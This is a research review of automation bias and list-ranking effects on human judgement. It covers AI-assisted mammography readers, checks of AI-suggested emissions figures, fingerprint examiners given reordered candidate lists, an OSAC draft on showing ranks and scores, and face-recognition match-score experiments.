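These large gaps overstate the harm. The team never compared these readings with readings done without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, so each gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones. Some of the 12 mammograms may also have been hard enough for many radiologists to get wrong alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the system was simulated, so the figures describe how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how a working product performs. The radiologists also did not simply copy the suggestions, since they got about a fifth of the mammograms wrong even when the correct category was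 on the screen.

Other studies also lack this comparison. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) counts a trainee's answer as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, so the count will include trainees who would have made the same mistake alone.

In a July 2026 study, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers judge mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The tool marked suspicious areas and gave each a score up to 100, but showed only those that scored at least 10. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

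The tool was wrong about 28 of the 60 cases in the final analysis, and in 14 of those it had missed a cancer. The median reader caught 71% of those cancers when working alone, but only 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking showed that readers also looked a little less closely when they had the tool, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

In the other 14 cases, the tool had marked something in a healthy breast. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the tool, up from 21% when working alone. On one normal mammogram, the tool's marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it when working alone, but only two did with the tool. A reader who was already worried about an area may have found a score of 35 reassuring. If so, the low score reduced her suspicion, as anchoring would predict.

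The order of the rounds could also explain the fall of 32 points. The readers always worked alone first, so by the second round they may have become generally less willing to raise an alarm. That would lower both the number of cancers they caught and the number of false alarms, but the change would have to be very large to account for a fall of that size.

False alarms from an AI misled inexperienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among the very experienced.

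Experience seems to have protected readers from false alarms in the brain scans but not from missed cancers in the mammograms. This may be because a false alarm marks a particular spot, which an expert can examine and see is harmless, while a missed cancer has no mark to prompt a second look. Similarly, a low position in a list affects choice mostly by making people less likely to look at the item. But the two studies used different images and few readers, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

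Other results are smaller or more favourable to AI. In a study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately incorrect recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. An experiment that makes the AI wrong in a third or half of cases measures how people respond to its errors, not how many errors people will make with a system that is usually right.

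Advice can also change people's confidence without changing their answer, so recording only their answers can miss part of its effect. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists to judge mammograms before they saw the AI output. When they then changed their category, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

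### Checking suggestions one at a time

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied how people check an AI system's answers, using an experiment with 2,784 participants. Participants looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. For each table, they saw a figure "according to the AI" and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared these suggestions by hand, using the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on the same task. Everyone checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

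They varied three things at random. The first was whether the opening three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. This made no noticeable difference to how people handled the rest, perhaps because they checked each table afresh or had already made up their minds about AI. Dratsch and colleagues opened with ten correct suggestions but had no group that started with wrong ones, so we can't tell whether that opening made their radiologists more trusting.

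The second was the effort needed to disagree. Half of the participants could reject a suggestion with a click, while the other half also had to enter the right figure. Those who had to enter it rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. The paper's abstract mentions only that participants who had to enter a figure missed more of the AI's errors. A firm that makes recruiters justify every departure from a ranking should probably expect fewer departures, both good and bad.

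The third, a 75 pence bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants, had no clear effect. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been trying their best, or that the bonus may have been too small.

People's attitudes to AI mattered more than any of these. A week before the main task, 1,230 participants filled in a survey about AI and automation. Those more favourable to AI let more errors through and were less accurate. But the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that affect how well they check tables.

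The experiment can't show how strongly the suggestions pulled people, because every participant saw one. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like mistyped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules about which emissions count. Some of the people who accepted the second kind may have been deferring to the AI, but others may have misunderstood the rules and would have written the same wrong figure without it.

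### Anchoring to one's own score

People may also anchor on scores they gave themselves, and academic peer review is one place where this could happen. At many computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and can then revise their score, but they seldom do. At NeurIPS 2016, a machine learning conference, reviewers changed their scores in fewer than 10% of reviews after the replies. Authors often complain about this. Anchoring is one possible cause, but the replies may also have been unconvincing.

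Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (2024), separated these explanations by staging a technical fault. They asked 108 researchers to review a fake paper they had written, whose main result appeared in an animated graph. The control group saw the full animation, in which the paper's method improved a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other group saw a frozen frame in which the rating reached only 2.23. After this second group had submitted their scores, the experimenters told them that a technical fault had stopped the animation, showed them the working version and let them revise their scores.

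By then, both groups had seen the same evidence. If reviewers anchor to their first scores, their revised scores should still be lower than the control group's.

The team measured the difference with a statistic called A, the chance that a randomly chosen control score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other group, with ties broken at random. A value of 0.50 means no difference. Before the correction, A was 0.64 for the scores on the paper's evaluation, the part that the graph affected, and 0.59 for the overall scores. After the correction, the values were 0.49 and 0.50, so the reviewers appear to have closed the whole gap.

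This is good evidence against a strong anchoring effect, at least for the evaluation scores. The initial difference in overall scores was small and not quite significant, so reviewers had less to correct. With 108 people, the trial could also have missed a weak effect on either kind of score. Reviewers also had an unusually easy reason to change their minds, because the graph was broken and nobody had to admit a mistake. At a real conference, by contrast, authors often tell a reviewer that she has misread their paper.

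Self-generated anchors can affect people's estimates. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. Students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there. But they had no time to work out the rest, whereas the reviewers could look at the new graph and reconsider.

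A reviewer who has written her own score knows the reasons for it, so if she marked a paper down for a weak result that turns out to be strong, she knows what to correct. A recruiter who sees "60" beside Demir's name usually doesn't know which parts of his application produced it, so she can't correct the score for a mistaken reason. The machine's score may also reflect information she doesn't have, which is a legitimate reason to move towards it. And she often sees the score before she has read anything, so it can affect what she looks for.

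On the other hand, people may defend their own scores out of pride or a wish to seem consistent, and they have no such reason to defend a machine's. Liu and colleagues' result suggests that people can still revise an early judgement, which is encouraging for any procedure that asks them to record one before they see the system's score.

### "Second of 8" and "fourth of 16"

A rank label such as "second out of eight" contains two numbers, and people focus more on the first. Bocconi University's *Second out of 8 or Fourth out of 16?* summarises eight experiments by Uri Barnea, Alice Moon and Jackie Silverman with more than 4,400 participants. People consistently preferred an option ranked second of eight to one ranked fourth of sixteen, although both are a quarter of the way down their lists.

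In one of the experiments, managers with hiring experience preferred a job candidate who ranked third of 12 in her department to one who ranked sixth of 24, even when they saw both side by side. In another, people made a real choice between two identical pens, and most took the one labelled second of 8 over the one labelled fourth of 16.

The researchers attribute this to people judging a rank by its distance from the top. Vanderbilt University's *Why Shorter Lists Win* (2026) compares the candidate who is third of 12, with two people above her and nine below, to the one who is sixth of 24, with five above and 18 below. Someone who counts only the people above will prefer the first candidate.

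This preference may not be entirely a mistake. Two candidates with the same percentile aren't necessarily equally good, because one department may be stronger than the other. Even if both departments are random samples from the same workforce, the candidates' expected positions in that workforce differ slightly. On average, the *k*th best of *n* people will stand *k*/(*n* + 1) of the way down the whole workforce. That is 3/13, or 23.1%, for the candidate from the small department and 6/25, or 24.0%, for the other, so a manager has a tiny reason to prefer the first.

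Two of the results suggest that people weren't reasoning this way. Participants preferred the reusable water bottle from the shorter list even when its percentile was worse. When managers saw percentiles instead of ranks, they no longer preferred the employee from the smaller group. Reminding people how many alternatives an option had beaten also weakened the preference for the shorter list. An employer whose software ranks applicants separately for each office could therefore reduce the problem by showing "top 25%" instead of "3rd of 12".

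Other researchers seem to have found the opposite, that an option looks better on a longer list. Poets&Quants' *Revisiting the Psychology of Rankings* (2024) describes an experiment with *The Godfather*, which was second in the film site IMDb's top 250. People rated it more highly when they saw the top 20 than when they saw only the top three. NYU Shanghai's *Beyond Rankings* reports ten studies of list length, which found effects on people's evaluations, their choices and how much they would pay.

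The two findings are consistent. In the *Godfather* experiment, the rank stayed at second and only the list length changed, and second of 20 sounds better than second of three. In Barnea, Moon and Silverman's experiments, the rank number doubled along with the length. People seem to partly account for length, but not enough to offset a doubled rank number.

The film result shows the clearer error. Everyone knew that the full list had 250 films, so *The Godfather* was second of 250 whichever part they saw. A recruitment tool could produce the same effect by accident. If it has ranked 250 applicants, the second-ranked applicant may look stronger on a screen that shows 20 of them than on one that shows three.

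A label such as "top 10" separates the 10th applicant from the 11th, even if their scores are almost the same. Coglode's *Top Ten Effect* summarises 2014 work by Isaac and Schindler, who found that people think a move from 11th to 10th is a bigger improvement than a move from 10th to 9th. People seem to divide long lists into groups that end in a 0 or a 5, so crossing into a new group feels important.

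These experiments did not test the label "Recommended". Like "top 10", it sets some options apart from the rest, but it is also advice about what to choose, and either could influence the reader. To distinguish the two effects, a researcher could randomly assign "Recommended" or a neutral label such as "Group A" to the same applicants and test whether "Recommended" has more influence.

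## What happened when fingerprint examiners were given reordered lists?

A displayed number can shift people's ratings and estimates without changing any decision. Fingerprint examiners have to decide on each print they compare, so an experiment with them can show whether the display changes decisions too. Dror and Wertheim gave working examiners altered lists without telling them. Moving the true match down the list had no detectable effect on how often examiners missed it, although in the first of three experiments they spent longer on it when it was at the top. False identifications clustered near the top, but there were few of them, and those prints may have looked more like the crime-scene mark.

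### How a fingerprint search works

A latent print, or mark, is a print from an unknown person, usually found at a crime scene and often partial or smudged. Either the examiner or the software picks out its features, such as the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. The software compares these with the prints in its database, scores each print for similarity and returns the highest-scoring ones as a ranked list. It can search tens of millions of prints in seconds, but it does not declare a match. The examiner compares each candidate with the mark and decides on identification, exclusion or "inconclusive".

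The more prints the software searches, the more likely it is to find one that comes from the wrong person but closely resembles the mark. Examiners rarely had this problem when detectives brought them the prints of a few suspects. It contributed to the FBI's mistaken match of a print to an innocent man after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Examiners should arguably require a closer resemblance when a print comes from a database search than when it comes from a suspect detectives have identified. Dror and Wertheim found no guidance on this from the profession's main bodies or from dozens of laboratories.

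### Moving the true match

Experiment 1 used 160 marks of medium or low quality, because context influences examiners more when a print is hard to read. For each mark, the researchers searched just over 3,000 fingerprint records with software from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They kept the top 10 candidates for half of the marks and the top 20 for the other half. They then made five versions of each list. One had no true match. In the others, they inserted the true match at the top, high on the list (second or third), low (eighth or 15th) or at the bottom.

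The 23 examiners were qualified to testify in court. They received the lists through the software they used for remote casework and believed the cases were real. This matters because people who know they are being tested may not believe the ranking, which would limit its influence on them. Each examiner got one version of each list, so different examiners saw the same pair of prints with the true match in different places. They had to compare every candidate, even after finding a match. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200.

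About half of the lists contained the true match. Examiners missed it 502 times out of 1,832, or 27.4%, by wrongly excluding it or calling it inconclusive. The counts in this table follow from the percentages that Dror and Wertheim give for each place:

| Place of the true match | Times shown | Times missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 920 | 241 | 26.2% |
| High (2nd or 3rd) | 304 | 86 | 28.3% |
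| Low (8th or 15th) | 304 | 95 | 31.3% |
| Bottom (10th or 20th) | 304 | 80 | 26.3% |

Examiners missed the true match about as often when it was at the top of the list as when it was at the very bottom. Its position had no significant main effect on these errors (p = .336). If position made no difference, gaps at least this large would still appear in about a third of such experiments.

The experiment could have failed to detect a modest effect of list position. Examiners missed 26.2% of the matches at the top of the list and 28.6% of those anywhere lower. If every comparison is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 2 percentage points fewer misses at lower positions to about 6.5 points more. A large increase in misses at lower positions is therefore unlikely, but an increase of a few points is quite possible and would matter to a laboratory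 that runs thousands of searches.

The result fits the examination model, in which list position matters because people don't look at every item. The examiners in this experiment had to examine the whole list. Some laboratories let examiners stop once they find a match, so a false identification near the top could keep them from seeing the true match below it. The experiment can't show how often that happens.

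### Quick and slow comparisons

Examiners spent significantly longer on the true match when it was at the top of the list than when it was high or low on the list (p < .001 for each) or at the bottom (p < .05). The extra button presses needed to submit the list inflated the times for the bottom position, but examiners still spent longer on the match when it was at the top.

Dror and Wertheim suggest that examiners expected less of the lower prints and gave them less attention. But if examiners worked from the top down, they may also have spent longer on the first print because they were still getting to know the mark. This could happen even if they had no expectations about the print.

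Quicker comparisons more often ended in a miss, and place seemed to matter more when examiners were quick (p = .007 for the interaction between place and time). The researchers' model predicts the log-odds of a miss, meaning the logarithm of the chance of missing a match divided by the chance of finding it. If L is the logarithm of the comparison time, their coefficients give:

match at the top: log-odds of a miss = 0.62 − 0.31 × L

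match lower down: log-odds of a miss = 1.97 − 0.59 × L

In Dror and Wertheim's model, examiners working fast enough to miss 50% of the matches lower in the list would miss only 40% of those at the top. With more time, both rates would fall to 29%. With more time still, examiners would miss 20% of the lower matches and 24% of the top ones. Dror and Wertheim describe the effect of position in the list as fading in longer comparisons, but in their model it reverses. The reversal occurs close to the average miss rate, which is why position could matter in quick comparisons and still have almost no effect overall.

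The study doesn't show that examiners missed matches because they rushed the lower prints. The researchers randomized the order of the list, but not how long examiners spent on each print. An examiner might quickly dismiss a print that is too smudged to compare, and she would probably have missed that match even if she had taken longer. Dror and Wertheim warn that the link between time and errors is only a correlation, yet they later conclude that examiners missed more matches because they spent less time on lower prints. If this effect were strong, misses should have become clearly more common further down the list, and they did not.

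### False identifications near the top

Examiners made 49 false identifications in Experiment 1, or 0.09% of all comparisons. Most were in the first two places on the list. The odds of a false identification fell by about 35% with each step down a list of 10 and by about 42% with each step down a list of 20.

Dror and Wertheim describe inserting the true match into lists that the software had made, so the other prints seem to have stayed in the software's order. The highest non-matching print would then usually have been the one the software had rated most similar to the mark. Examiners may have falsely identified that print more often because of its position, its resemblance to the mark, or both. Expedia's usual hotel order has the same problem, because the better hotels are also nearer the top.

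Resemblance alone could produce false identifications whether or not a list contains the true match. Dror and Wertheim reject this explanation. They argue that if resemblance were responsible, false identifications would occur only in lists without the true match, because the true match would be the most similar print whenever it was present. That would follow if examiners chose the most similar print from the whole list, but they judge the prints one at a time. If the print in first place looks enough like a smudged mark to fool an examiner, she may declare a match before she sees the true one in 15th place.

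Many of the 49 errors may also have been accidental clicks. In 37 cases, the examiner had declared more than one match in the same list, although every examiner knew that a list could contain only one. Examiners said the likely causes were double-clicking and falling into a rhythm of clicking the wrong button. Dror and Wertheim were reluctant to exclude these cases, since a high place on the list might itself make people careless, so they analysed the data with and without them. When they were excluded, the clustering of the 12 remaining errors near the top was still significant in lists of 10 (p = .007) but not in lists of 20 (p = .090).

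Examiners made four false identifications in the lists of 20 that contained the true match. Each time, the wrongly identified print was in first or second place and the true match was lower down. These cases are weak evidence that a high place led an examiner to choose the wrong print over the right one, because all four disappear when the possible clerical errors are removed. This means the examiner had declared at least two matches in each of those lists, and one of them could have been the true one.

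A better test would shuffle the non-matching prints as well. If examiners wrongly identified the same lookalike more often in first place than in tenth, its resemblance to the mark could not explain the difference. The test would need far more comparisons or much more deceptive prints, because false identifications are rare.

### Scores attached to the wrong prints

Experiments 2 and 3 used new marks and new lists. In both, the researchers widened the range of scores in some lists, so that the best and worst candidates appeared further apart. In some lists they also shuffled the images but left the scores in order, so that a print could appear beside another print's score. In Experiment 3, they also controlled the position of the true match, as they had in Experiment 1.

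| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True matches shown | 1,832 | 1,224 | 1,832 |
| True matches missed | 27.4% | 24.8% | 15.6% |
| False identifications | 49 | 31 | 22 |
| Effect of the true match's place on misses | None detected (p = .336) | Not tested separately | None detected (p = .884) |
| Effect of reordering the images on misses | Not tested separately | More misses (p = .004) | None detected (p = .568) |

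Reordering raised the odds of a miss by about 47% in Experiment 2. If half of the true matches were in reordered lists, the miss rate rose from roughly 21% to 28%. In Experiment 3, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction.

Examiners missed more true matches with reordered lists in Experiment 2, but reordering had no effect in Experiment 3, perhaps because it moved the true match only in Experiment 2. There, reordering cut the average score beside the true match from 2,936 to 1,539, so it must have moved many true matches from near the top of the list to lower places. In Experiment 3, the researchers set the true match's place separately, so reordering may have moved only the other prints. But if a lower place caused the extra misses in Experiment 2, moving the true match down in Experiment 3 should also have caused some, and it didn't. The low score beside the match might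 have caused them instead, or the result from Experiment 2 might be partly luck.

Neither experiment tested blinding. The examiners saw what looked like an ordinary list, ordered from the highest score to the lowest, but the researchers had put images beside the wrong scores. An examiner who took less care over a print with a low score was relying on information that is usually good but was false here. Similarly, suppose someone swapped Adler's and Demir's applications on the recruiter's screen but left the scores of 91 and 60 in place. The recruiter might well choose badly, but that would tell us little about how she would choose without scores.

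If examiners saw no scores and knew that the order meant nothing, they might examine every print as carefully as they now examine the first, or only as carefully as they now examine the tenth. The extra misses in Experiment 2 measure the harm of believing a wrong ranking. They are a reason to worry about inaccurate software, but they aren't evidence for or against hiding an accurate ranking.

In Experiment 2, a print's place in the list again predicted false identifications (p < .001 for both list lengths), but this does not settle whether place or similarity to the mark caused them. Place was unrelated to similarity in the reordered lists, but the analysis pooled these with the lists in the software's order, and 31 errors were too few to examine the two kinds of list separately. Even in the reordered lists, the top print had the highest score beside it, so the score, rather than the place,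 might have misled people. Reordering also more than tripled the odds of a false identification in lists of 10 (p = .025), but had no clear effect in lists of 20 (p = .241).

Experiment 3 did not repeat either of the earlier findings about time. The true match's position in the list had no detectable effect on how long examiners looked at it (p = .299). The interaction between position and time was reversed, with longer comparisons linked to more misses, especially when the match was lower in the list. Dror and Wertheim call these estimates surprising. They chose this model by removing terms one at a time until only the useful ones were left. That method can pick up chance patterns, so the reversal may not be real. Still, only one experiment supports the idea that position matters mainly in quick comparisons, and the only other experiment to test it found the opposite pattern.

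### Did examiners ignore the scores?

Dror and Wertheim state in their abstract that examiners "were unaffected by the scores of the matching prints". This is reasonable if they mean the deliberate changes in the range of scores, which had no significant main effect on misses in Experiment 2 (p = .186) or Experiment 3 (p = .467).

The scores also mattered. In Experiment 3, examiners spent longer on true matches with higher scores (p = .001), and the researchers call the scores "very important in terms of the time spent viewing a candidate". In Experiment 2, examiners were less likely to miss a true match with a higher score, and time made less difference to their accuracy when the score was high. Dror and Wertheim presume that examiners were deferring to the score.

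That is plausible, but in the lists that kept their original order, a high score also meant that the print resembled the mark. Examiners may have found these matches easier for that reason and ignored the score. To separate the effect of the score from that of the resemblance, the researchers would have had to show the same print with a high score to some examiners and a low score to others, then compare the results for each print.

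The abstract ends with a milder claim, that rank affects examiners more than scores do, but this isn't well supported either. Moving the true match to a different position in the list had no detectable effect on how often examiners missed it in either experiment that tested this directly. In Experiment 3, the score predicted viewing time but list position did not.

The summary of the 2012 journal article on the first experiment made the findings sound stronger than the original report had. It said that the position of the matching print affected false exclusions and false inconclusives. It left out that position had no main effect on either, and that the effect appeared only after the researchers took comparison time into account. Someone who read only the summary would expect examiners to miss noticeably more matches when they were lower on the list. In the original report, Dror and Wertheim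 wrote that it would be premature to recommend best practices from this study alone.

### How accurate are examiners with today's searches?

A more recent study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), measured how accurately examiners judge the prints that a very large database returns. The researchers assigned each of 156 practising examiners 100 pairs, each made up of a mark and a print from the FBI's Next Generation Identification system. In 80 of the pairs the mark and print came from different people, and in 20 they came from the same person. The researchers collected 14,224 responses.

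| Response | Prints from the same person | Prints from different people |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Mark of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The false identification rate of 0.2% amounts to roughly two dozen errors. It isn't comparable with the 0.09% in Experiment 1, because a list of 20 candidates from only 3,000 records will probably include many that look little like the mark, and each of those easy exclusions lowers the rate. The researchers had worried that a bigger database would lead to more false identifications than in a similar 2009 study, but found no evidence that it had.

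Dror and Wertheim counted both exclusions and inconclusive decisions as misses. By that measure, these examiners missed 21.7% of the true matches, and they set aside another 15.8% because they judged the mark to have no value. By comparison, the 27.4% in Experiment 1 doesn't look unusual for difficult marks.

One participant made most of the false identifications, and no two examiners made the same one. If one or two of the 23 examiners in Experiment 1 likewise made most of the 49 false identifications, the cluster near the top of the list could reflect those examiners' habits more than a general tendency. Analyses that treat every comparison as independent make such a pattern look more certain than it is.

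Examiners in the 2025 study judged pairs of prints rather than lists, so it can't show whether ranking influences them. Its figures are useful mainly as a benchmark. Examiners made about 2 false identifications per 1,000 comparisons, so a study would have to be very large to detect whether shuffling reduces that rate.

### The gap between first and second

The case for keeping the scores is stronger now than when Dror and Wertheim wrote, because the software has improved. *Next Generation Identification system* (Tom, Knorr and Davis, 2022) reports tests by the FBI Laboratory's latent print units, which reduced the number of candidates they compared in each search as the matching algorithm became more accurate.

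In the tests, the best sign that the first candidate was the true match was its lead over the second. When the lead was 1,200 points or more, the first candidate was the true match in 99.3% of trials. A large lead means that no other candidate in the database had a similar score. In the recruiter's list, the equivalent would be Adler's three-point lead over Lis, not her score of 91. Tom and colleagues suggest that laboratories could use the lead for extra quality checks. They attribute the shorter lists to the better algorithm, not to any rule about the lead.

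A figure such as 99.3% also depends on how often the right person is in the database. Suppose a lead of 1,200 points appears in half of the searches where the person is there, and in 4 out of every 1,000 where the person isn't. With 1,000 searches of each kind, 500 of these leads will point to the right person and 4 won't, so 99% are correct. But if the person is in the database in only 200 of the 2,000 searches, 100 leads will be correct and about 7 will be wrong, so only 93% are correct, even though the software is equally good. Dror and Wertheim note that most searches in real casework don't find a match, so a laboratory would need to check the figure against its own cases before relying on it.

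Shuffling a list and hiding the scores would take this information away from examiners. A laboratory's software could still use it, for example to flag a decision for review when an examiner has excluded a top-ranked candidate whose score was far above the others.

### A draft recommendation on rank and score

The Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), which NIST administers, develops standards for American forensic laboratories. Its August 2026 draft, *Best Practice Recommendations for the Use of Automated Biometric Identification Systems (ABIS)*, recommends that each laboratory set its own policy on displaying rank and score, and does not tell laboratories to hide either one. The policy should "balance the improved accuracy from viewing this data against the potential for bias". The draft also recommends safeguards, such as revealing the information in stages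 or hiding it from a second examiner.

This wording assumes that seeing the rank and score makes examiners more accurate. Dror and Wertheim had treated that as a question for research, and none of their experiments compared examiners who saw a ranking with examiners who didn't. The six works in the draft's bibliography, which OSAC describes as incomplete, cover topics such as data formats, security and links between systems. Judging by their titles, none studies how examiners respond to a ranking.

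The draft is best read as a proposal, although a notice at the front states that OSAC has approved it for listing on the OSAC Registry, its list of endorsed standards. The agenda for OSAC's *Forensic Science Standards Board Meeting* (2026), held on 19 August, places the draft among the documents still under review and open to comment that month, and it is not among the 14 standards that OSAC (2026) added to the Registry on 1 September. According to OSAC, a listing requires at least a two-thirds vote from both the subcommittee that proposed the document and the board. Even if the draft were listed, its recommendations would not be compulsory.

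OSAC also recommends that laboratories decide how many candidates each type of search should return, weighing the chance of finding a match against the staff time needed to compare them. For latent prints, it recommends that they review that number every year, along with any thresholds for automatic decisions and the score gap, using their own records of where on the list the matches turned up. This is sensible, but if examiners do overlook true matches low on the list, those matches won't appear in the records, and the laboratory may wrongly conclude that it can safely shorten the list. It could check for this by planting known matches low on the list, as Dror and Wertheim did.

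The draft also recommends that laboratories record every candidate's score and rank, the decision on each, and which candidates each examiner viewed. A laboratory could use these records to find out whether its examiners skip prints lower on the list. The system could store the scores without showing them to examiners.

The OSAC draft would have laboratories focus their periodic reviews on decisions that disagree with the score, such as a declared match with a low score or a rejected candidate with a high one. Reviewers would catch some missed identifications this way, but they would be less likely to catch a wrong identification of a high-scoring lookalike at the top of the list, because that decision agrees with the score. Examiners who knew about the rule might also become reluctant to depart from the ranking. For some identifications that follow a search, including those in high-profile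 cases or with a complex comparison, the draft suggests extra checks such as blind verification, in which a second examiner judges the prints without knowing the first examiner's conclusion.

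## Do match scores mislead people who check face-recognition results?

Face searches produce ranked lists much like those that fingerprint examiners receive, but many of the people who check the faces are untrained. In the experiment that tested displayed scores most directly, random scores changed how similar people thought the faces were, but had no detectable effect on which face they picked. Labels reading "same person" or "different people" changed people's decisions. However, even when the software helping them was always right, people still made mistakes because they often overruled it.

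### One face, several candidates

A face search starts with a probe, an image of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's security camera. Software compares it with a gallery of stored photographs, such as mugshots or driving-licence pictures, and returns the most similar ones as candidates. Someone then decides which candidate is the person in the probe, or that none of them is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* cautions that any confidence level shown beside a candidate may not be the true probability of a match.

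Passport offices, like police, do this work. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* explains that staff at the Australian Passport Office look through a candidate list for each application, because a match with someone else's passport photograph may indicate fraud. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, specialist examiners were right 69.1% of the time on lists of this kind. Ordinary review staff were right 48.1% of the time, almost the same as students (47.6%). Each list had eight faces, so guessing would have produced far fewer right answers.

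*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Clothier and colleagues in which a more accurate algorithm found more convincing lookalikes. Examiners were then worse at picking the true match and at rejecting lists that didn't contain one. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), reviewers wrongly accepted more non-matching pairs when the software had rated the two faces as more similar. As with fingerprints, a high score usually goes with a close resemblance, so researchers have to assign scores at random to measure the effect of the score itself.

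### Random scores on three faces

The psychologists Cecelia Stewart and Jeff Kukucka did this in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. They told 149 online participants that the task was to compare two face-recognition programs. The probe was a real surveillance image, and the candidates were three presumably innocent lookalikes the researchers had found through Google. Participants compared each face with the probe for as long as they liked, rated the similarity from 1 to 7, and then chose one of the three or "none of them".

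| Score shown | Mean similarity rating | Share of the 110 people who picked someone |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The ratings followed the scores, but the choices split almost evenly (38, 35 and 37). With only 110 choices, the true share for the top score could be anywhere from about 26% to 43%, so a moderate effect is still possible.

The two results are hard to fit together. If everyone had picked the face they rated highest, nearly half should have chosen the face marked 98 and just over a fifth the face marked 84. This is a rough estimate from the gap between the ratings, and it treats each person's three ratings as independent. The scores may have changed how people used the rating scale without changing whom they recognised, which is one of psychologists' explanations of anchoring. Or the scores may have mainly moved the ratings of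 the 37 people who then chose nobody. The raw data are public, so someone could check.

### A criminal record changed the choice

The same participants did a second task with a different robbery and three new faces. Stewart and Kukucka randomly assigned each candidate a piece of biography. One had past convictions for similar crimes, one was already in prison when this crime took place, and one had served in the US Coast Guard.

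| Biography | Mean similarity rating | Share of the 84 people who picked someone |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

Here the choices differed significantly (p = .002), but the overall difference in ratings fell just short of significance (p = .058). Twenty-two people picked a man who, according to the screen, was in prison when the robbery happened. The researchers suspect that some participants noticed the word "incarcerated" and missed the dates.

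Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a biography changed people's choices when a score didn't because a story may influence people more than a number. They also point out that the faces in the biography task were all Black and those in the score task were all White. Most participants were White, and people find faces of another race harder to match, which may leave more room for other information to influence their choices.

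The wording of the question may also have contributed, because participants had to say who had committed the crime. Past robberies are some evidence of that, though not of whose face is in a photograph, so using them wasn't absurd. The danger is that a detective may later treat the identification as evidence from the face alone and count the man's record again as a second reason to suspect him.

### What the experiment can support

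The highest score always came first, so position may also have affected the ratings. Rotating the scores through the three positions would have separated the effect of score from that of position. This is less of a problem for the choices, because score and position together had no detectable effect on them. Position could have hidden a real effect of the score only if being listed first made people less likely to choose a result by about as much as the high score made them more likely to choose it. In the biography task, the researchers varied the information independently of position.

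Most participants failed the attention check, which asked which of six statements about what they had seen were true. Only 21 of the 149 (14.1%) made fewer than two errors. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would do that about 11% of the time. Stewart and Kukucka had planned to exclude the rest, but kept them when they saw how few participants would remain.

They argue that inattentive participants make an effect look smaller than it is. That is reasonable, but inattention also makes the lack of an effect on choices less informative, since people who barely noticed the scores can't have been much influenced by them. However, the check tested memory at the end of the session, and a score can affect a judgement even if the person soon forgets it.

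A peer reviewer, whose comments appear alongside *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, objected that trained examiners work slowly, feature by feature, and make more cautious decisions. The reviewer also noted that each participant did only one search of each kind and so couldn't learn how reliable the scores were. Stewart and Kukucka answer the point about training well, citing a report that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training and that untrained users at seven US agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. They have no similarly good answer to the point about single searches. The results may also partly reflect the particular faces used, because each task had only three.

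Neither list contained the right person, which is the most important limitation for anyone deciding whether to hide scores. The 74% of participants who picked a face in the score task were therefore all wrong. The experiment could show that a score does harm, but not that it helps people find the true match.

Stewart and Kukucka call it "dangerously misguided" to defend contextual information by saying that it can improve accuracy. They argue that a correct answer based on irrelevant information doesn't come from the examiner's expertise. This argument is persuasive for a criminal record but much less so for a match score, which the software computes from the same two faces that the examiner is comparing.

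### "Same person" or "different people"

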